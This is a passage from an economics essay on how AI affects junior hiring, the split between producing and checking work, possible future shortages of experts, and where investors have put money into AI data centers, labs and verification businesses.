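Gan, whose formula for the share of output that people can check appeared earlier, also used employment data to test the difference between producing work and judging it. Gan had a language model score all 19,265 tasks in a US government catalog from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. Entering patient data scores 95, inspecting welds against a specification scores 12, and deciding which grant proposals to fund scores 5. Four people also scored a sample of 200 tasks. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the model's, although two people scoring the same task differed by 24 points on average.

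The execution score is a rough measure of how checkable work is. Complex heart surgery scores 90 although its quality may not be clear for months, and checking a text for spelling counts as evaluation although software does it easily. Still, the score can separate jobs with similar exposure scores. AI can do a comparable share of programmers' and credit analysts' tasks, but programmers' work is mostly execution and credit analysts' is mostly evaluation.

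If AI were cutting demand for workers who produce output and sparing those who judge it, the gap in employment growth between them should have widened after 2022. Gan compared 323 groups of white-collar occupations over four periods. Employment in occupations that scored 10 points higher on execution grew more slowly, by about 0.9 percentage points a year in 2012–2016, 1.4 in 2016–2019, 1.0 in 2019–2022 and 1.4 in 2022–2025. The gap existed a decade before ChatGPT and did not detectably change when ChatGPT arrived, but Gan could have reliably detected a change only if the gap had roughly doubled.

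Most of the difference is also between broad families of occupations. Over 2019–2025, a score 10 points higher went with about 7 percent less growth. Among occupations in the same family, the difference was only 1.4 percent, which could be chance. Health care, education and management involve a lot of judging and have grown for reasons such as an aging population. Office support involves a lot of producing and began shrinking well before AI could draft text. A researcher who looked only at the years since 2022 could easily credit AI with a trend that would have continued without it.

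The evidence from exposure scores is less clear. Occupations where AI could do more of the work grew more slowly in every period. This relationship was stronger in 2022–2025 than during the pandemic, but not significantly stronger than in 2016–2019.

In a test of seniority, Gan found no evidence that workers aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations became less likely to be employed after 2022, relative to workers aged 35 to 64. This does not contradict the payroll study, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the whole effect in hiring into an occupation. Gan's survey data do not show such hiring, because they record only whether people in the labor force have a job. A computer science graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café counts as employed.

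The age gap is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it looks, because even a small cut in the workforce greatly shrinks the youngest group if employers make the cut by hiring less. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, 2,500 at each age from 22 to 61, and 2,500 retire each year. If employers hire 1,500 people aged 22 each year instead of 2,500, total employment falls by 4 percent in four years, but the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 40 percent. This example does not assume that juniors are easier to replace than seniors. A steady decline since 2012 would have reduced the young group long before 2022, so something must have changed around then, but it could be anything that made employers want slightly fewer workers.

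### Remote work as a rival cause

Working from home also spread through white-collar occupations just before ChatGPT appeared. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have mistaken some effects of remote work for effects of AI. They use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

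Occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones AI can help with, and rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Used alone, either ranking predicts that by 2025 juniors' share of new hires fell about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher. When Lambert and Schindler include both rankings, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI shrinks sharply, often to something indistinguishable from zero. They also found that employers who advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

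Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree with Lambert and Schindler. When they add Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point gap falls only to 15. They also find slower employment growth for young people in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where remote work is an unlikely cause. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors. The teams may disagree because one uses payrolls and the other online career profiles, and because they define "junior" differently.

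Gan describes a Harvard study that compares firms instead of occupations, using résumé records for about 65 million US workers. At firms that advertised for people to build generative AI into their work, junior employment fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, because hiring slowed. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. The firms that placed these ads may differ from others in many ways, which could explain some of the decline. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot avoids much of that problem by using the dates of contract reviews, but its margins of error are wide.

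A Brookings Institution review calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That was a fair assessment of the comparisons between occupations. Combined with the studies of individual firms, the evidence now makes it likely that AI has had some effect on junior hiring, but it isn't enough to estimate how much of the 19 percent AI caused.

### Why a company hires someone who can't do the job yet

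Lambert and Schindler set out a model of junior hiring that is useful whichever cause matters more. A company hires a junior partly for the work they do now and partly for the senior they may become:

value of a junior = (output − supervision − wage + chance of promotion × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + chance of promotion + chance of leaving)

Suppose a junior produces $70,000 of work a year, takes up $20,000 of a senior's time and earns $60,000, so the company loses $10,000 a year. Each year the junior has a 25 percent chance of promotion and a 20 percent chance of leaving. The company expects to gain $100,000 from a senior over the whole time the senior stays, so the chance of promotion is worth $25,000 a year, or $15,000 after subtracting the loss. Dividing $15,000 by 0.5, the sum of the 5 percent interest rate and the chances of promotion and leaving, gives a value of $30,000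 for the junior. Hiring makes sense if recruitment costs less than that.

Remote work raises the cost of supervision and slows learning. If supervision rises to $25,000 and the chance of promotion falls to 20 percent, the value of hiring a junior drops to about $11,000. AI reduces what the junior's output is worth. If that output falls to $55,000 because AI does part of the work cheaply, the value of hiring the junior drops to zero.

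The two causes have the same effect on hiring but need different remedies. Lambert and Schindler are somewhat optimistic about their result because managers can bring juniors into the office and supervise them better. But no management practice can restore the price of work that AI does for almost nothing. AI could still make juniors worth hiring by making seniors more valuable. In the example, if the value of a senior rises from $100,000 to $160,000, a junior is worth $30,000 again. The company benefits only if it keeps the people it trains, and a rival that didn't pay for the training can offer a newly trained senior more money.

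Job advertisements suggest that many employers would rather not train beginners. According to a PwC analysis reported by Fortune (2026), entry-level openings that ask for senior skills have grown 35 percent since 2019, while traditional entry-level openings have shrunk 10 percent. In the most AI-exposed occupations, 52 percent of the new skills in entry-level advertisements were ones that employers used to expect of experienced workers, compared with 7 percent in the least exposed. However, the people hired may lack many of the skills advertised.

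### How long a shortage would take to appear

A reviewer who spots a dangerous line of code has usually written dangerous code and had to fix it. If people learn to judge by producing, a company that gives the producing to AI also removes the training of its future judges. Gan's model of this has two parts. People gain skill in evaluation from the execution they do themselves, and lose some of it over time. The number of experts then follows from hiring years earlier:

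experts next year = experts this year × (1 − share who leave) + new experts from juniors hired L years ago

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, 3.3 percent of them leave each year, and juniors hired ten years earlier replace them. If employers cut junior hiring by a fifth in 2023 and never restore it, the profession still has 1,000 experts in 2033. It has about 943 in 2043 and 900 in 2054, and the number slowly approaches 800.

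Employers would see no shortage of experts for ten years. If they noticed the shortage in 2033 and doubled their hiring at once, the new experts would be ready in 2043. Meanwhile, AI would be increasing the amount of work that needs checking. In Gan's own scenarios, which use delays of 6, 10 and 15 years, the number of experts begins to fall in about 2028, 2032 or 2037. Those dates follow from the assumed delays, and Gan does not estimate how large the fall would be.

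If producing work teaches judgment, experts who started their careers with AI should each judge less well than those who started without it. Nobody can test this yet, because Gan's data end in 2025. A later fall in the number of experts wouldn't settle the question, because any long cut in hiring would cause one.

There are good reasons to doubt that the shortage will happen. AI could change a lot in ten years, and machines may take over much of the checking before the missing juniors would have become experts. Gan assumes that people will always do some of the evaluation, because someone has to certify the work and accept liability, but the amount could be small. Higher pay for scarce experts would also attract people from neighboring occupations faster than the model allows.

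Juniors might also learn faster with AI. Lambert and Schindler cite work that emphasizes how AI helps junior workers and lowers the barriers to many jobs. A new programmer who has AI write the routine code may spend the first year on design problems that programmers used to reach in their fifth. But a programmer who accepts the code without reading it learns little, and companies encourage this when they reward the number of finished changes.

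How well people can learn a job without doing it probably depends on how easily the work can be checked. A trainee radiologist can practice on thousands of old mammograms whose outcomes are known, much as a program does. No similar set of known answers exists for deciding what a customer needs or whether a merger is wise, so a trainee has to watch an experienced person decide and then deal with the results. If that is right, the loss of junior jobs would do the most harm in work that depends on judgment, where AI is also slowest to replace the missing experts.

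### Telephone operators

Young workers have lost a common entry-level job to machines before. In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. An operator connected each call by hand, and the caller knew within seconds whether the connection was right. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times.

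Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but the young women who reached working age afterward were about as likely to have a job as before. More of them worked in offices and in services such as restaurants. But ten years later, the women who had already been working as operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

So far AI has had the opposite effect from automatic telephone exchanges, as experienced workers have kept their jobs and newcomers have had trouble getting hired. One likely reason is that a new exchange replaced most of its operators at once, while AI does only part of a programmer's or an analyst's job. A company that needs slightly fewer people can just hire fewer. If AI came to do whole jobs, experienced workers would lose this protection.

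Newcomers in the 1930s could also move into office work, which was growing and unaffected by the new switches. Today's exposed occupations include much of that office work. Even so, young people's employment in less exposed occupations rose by about 10 percent, but the payroll study does not show whether those jobs pay as well or offer as much chance of advancement.

The lost operator jobs also did not train people for work the telephone company would need later. Once a machine connected the calls, a city needed few experienced operators, so it mattered little that nobody was learning the work. By contrast, companies that have stopped hiring junior programmers still employ senior ones to review the code.

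## Where investors have put their money

Investors who expect AI to take over checkable work must still decide which companies will profit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that returns will go to whatever stays scarce, such as checking, trusted data and liability. Catalini and colleagues therefore advise investors to fund work that makes it possible to check results that are now unmeasured and to insure results that can be checked.

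A rival prediction is that returns will go to the owners of computing power and the leading models for as long as capacity is short. When data centers are full, customers bid against one another for chips, and the price can stay well above the cost of supplying them. Both predictions could come true at different times, but so far investors have put almost all their money behind the second.

### Data centers

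In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put more than $210 billion into capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts for years. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times as much as two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

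The four companies used to pay for this easily. In the year to September 2025, they had $209 billion in operating cash left after capital spending. A year later they had $62 billion, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than they took in. Epoch AI calculates that if spending continues on its trend, the combined surplus of these four and Oracle will fall to zero or below. To increase spending further, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. According to S&P Global (2026), past investment booms began to reverse when the return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it.

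Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest goes to data centers, which last 7 to 40 years. If all four companies divide $730 billion the same way and their buildings last 20 years on average, one year's spending will cost them about $92 billion a year for the next six years, before electricity and staff. Ordinary cloud customers will cover some of that, and part of Amazon's spending is outside its cloud business, but much of the rest has to come from AI revenue.

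There is good evidence that capacity is short. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Earlier in the year it had $80 billion of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of power, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*.

The supply of computing power is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work.

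Revenue grew faster than capacity, with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rising at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If revenue grows 7.5-fold in a year while capacity grows 4.6-fold, each unit of capacity earns about 1.6 times as much at the end of the year. A shortage of capacity could explain this, but so could better models or a shift of chips from other uses to the two companies. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, or about 4.4-fold a year, which is no faster than the earlier growth in capacity. Any shortage may therefore have stopped getting worse.

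### What the laboratories earn from code

Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public, so its accounts are now unusually easy to see. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts its revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to determine. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that its annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. By November OpenAI had revised the figure to about $50 billion, partly because of an accounting change, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion.

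The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently, as You and Bye explain. If a customer pays $100 for tokens through a cloud company that keeps $20, OpenAI books $80 and Anthropic books the full $100. Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than it looks.

Coding accounts for much of the growth. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, when Anthropic's total was $14 billion. That is about 18 percent, but coding's true share must be higher because the figure leaves out other companies' coding tools, whose makers pay for Anthropic's models by the token. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* attributes Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI largely to its coding tools, and You and Bye suggest that this year's acceleration may have come from coding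 agents becoming good enough to rely on.

Companies also spend much more per person on AI for coding than for other office work. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user of Claude who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The software company that He and colleagues studied spent more than 11 times as much per developer on Claude Code. That company set no limit on AI use, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Still, the difference would be expected if companies pay most for AI where they can check its output.

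### Who collects from the laboratories

Much of this revenue goes to the owners of data centers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, about $5.5 billion, and made an operating profit of about 8 percent. In early 2025 it spent 251 percent of its revenue on computing, so it now keeps a much larger share of what customers pay.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it computing and resell its models. Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for future computing, by Rijo's count. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their marketplaces, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. The three companies can therefore profit from Anthropic's success even if its margins shrink, but they would lose heavily if it failed to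 pay.

Ownership of computing is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (the four above and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

### Money for checking

The businesses that Catalini and colleagues favor are much smaller. AI labs buy training environments and pay experts to write and grade the tasks in them. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year.

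Some investors have backed companies that sell the checking itself. Harmonic, which builds AI that writes machine-checked proofs, raised $120 million in November 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which audits and insures AI agents, launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding.

| Use of the money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 |
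| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | $5.5 billion | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's training environments, as discussed | More than $1 billion | Year from September 2025 |
| Surge AI's revenue | More than $1 billion | 2024 |
| Harmonic's funding round | $120 million | November 2025 |
| Funding for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $15 million | July 2025 |

The figures for checking are at least a year old, and the market has probably grown since. But even if Surge's revenue and Mercor's payments to experts had together grown tenfold, to about $15 billion, they would equal only 2 percent of the four companies' capital spending.

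A small market can still be very profitable, but training data has a weakness as an investment because a laboratory pays for each training task only once. If the task helps a model learn to prepare expense reports, the laboratory earns money each time a customer uses that skill. Like the experts in the codifier's curse, the supplier gives away what makes it valuable, so it has to keep finding work that models cannot yet do.

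Lean, the proof checker, is free, so proof companies can charge only for writing the proofs, which the leading laboratories' models now do very well. Insurance may be the better business, because training better models won't easily remove the need for someone to pay when an agent makes a costly mistake. The startup's $15 million understates the money behind AI insurance, since large insurers can put up the capital for claims.

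Employers may spend far more on wages for checking work than investors put into companies that sell checking. The 1.69 million software developers in the US earn about $250 billion a year in total, so if they spend a tenth of their time reviewing code, that costs their employers about $25 billion a year. A shortage of checking might therefore raise the pay of good reviewers without creating many companies to invest in.

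### Software companies' shares

Investors have also had to judge which existing companies AI will hurt. In early February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal and other office work, shares in many software and information companies fell sharply. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16 percent in one day.

Economists use event studies to measure how a share price reacts to an announcement. They compare the share's movement with the movement predicted from the rest of the market. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and it falls 16 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, the market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the fall. Economists attribute the other 14.8 to the company's own news. The method can't separate the announcement's effect from that of other company or industry news on the same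 day, and it misses any effect that investors had already expected.

A small change in expectations can also cause a large fall in a company's value. Suppose investors want a return of 9 percent a year from a company whose profit they expect to grow by 4 percent a year forever. A standard formula divides annual profit by the difference between the two rates, which values the company at 20 times its profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to about 3 percent, the value falls by 16 percent. So such a fall is consistent with investors expecting the company to keep growing, only more slowly. The fall reflects their fears about future profits. Official figures do not yet show much of a decline in business software prices.

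### If checkable output becomes a commodity

Investors in computing and models face a similar danger. If two AI systems write code that passes the same tests, their products are nearly the same, and a customer can switch to the cheaper one. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the price of such work to fall toward the cost of the computing.

Suppose a laboratory has revenue of 100, spends 48 on computing and 44 on everything else, and keeps 8, roughly Anthropic's proportions in the second quarter. If a rival forces it to cut prices by 20 percent and customers buy the same amount as before, revenue falls to 80 and the profit of 8 becomes a loss of 12. To earn 8 again, the laboratory would have to sell about 63 percent more. (This assumes that all its computing costs rise with sales. Some of them pay for training new models, so the real figure would be lower.)

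Customers already receive part of the gain from better models. Anthropic reports in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. At that rate, customers have to buy about 67 percent more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. Their purchases grew by far more than that this year, but businesses are also looking more closely at what they get for their money. In a survey by the consulting firm Bain, 40 percent of nearly 1,000 companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

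Share prices suggest that investors expect businesses that use AI to gain too. S&P Global finds that, relative to their profits, other large US companies look more expensive by historical standards than the ones building the data centers. It links this to hopes that AI will make those other companies more efficient. Those hopes would be right if competition among AI suppliers passes most of the savings on to the businesses that use AI. But if those businesses also compete hard with one another, most of the savings will go to their own customers.

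### The case for and against present valuations

The best argument for today's prices is that demand has kept exceeding forecasts. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Such growth is almost unheard of for companies this large, according to You and Bye.

Customers also have room to spend more. Half of the 500 largest US companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments came to less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses in the third quarter, according to Fried. Anthropic has begun to make an operating profit. Its net loss of about $81 billion for the first half of the year came mostly from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which used no cash. If models keep improving, companies could also come to pay for work that is hard to check as readily as they pay for code.

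The opposing case is that much of Anthropic's spending is fixed. Anthropic has promised to buy $637 billion of computing, according to Fried, or about nine and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave at any time, and five of them supply about a quarter of its revenue. If growth slows, Anthropic will still owe minimum payments for computing it doesn't need.

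Fried discusses a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic. If an investor buying at that price wants 10 percent a year for five years and expects the market to value a mature Anthropic at 25 times its annual profit, the company would have to be worth about $3.2 trillion and earn $129 billion a year by the end of that period. Whether it could earn that much depends heavily on competition.

| Profit as a share of revenue after five years | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
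|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $429 billion | about 45 percent |
| 10 percent | $1.29 trillion | about 80 percent |

*Starting from third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year.*

Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to an analyst Fried quotes. With a 30 percent margin, Anthropic would need revenue equal to more than a quarter of that spending. With a 10 percent margin, it would need the equivalent of most of that spending, or would have to take over work that companies now pay people to do.

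The first row is demanding but plausible for a company that has just grown 45 percent in three months. The second is very hard to believe unless AI also takes over a large part of judgment work. Present valuations therefore seem to depend on either the leading models staying scarce for years or AI spreading well beyond tasks with easily checked results. The cloud companies are somewhat safer because they can rent their chips to whichever laboratory wins, but they would still lose if the shortage ended while they were paying for equipment that wears out in six years.
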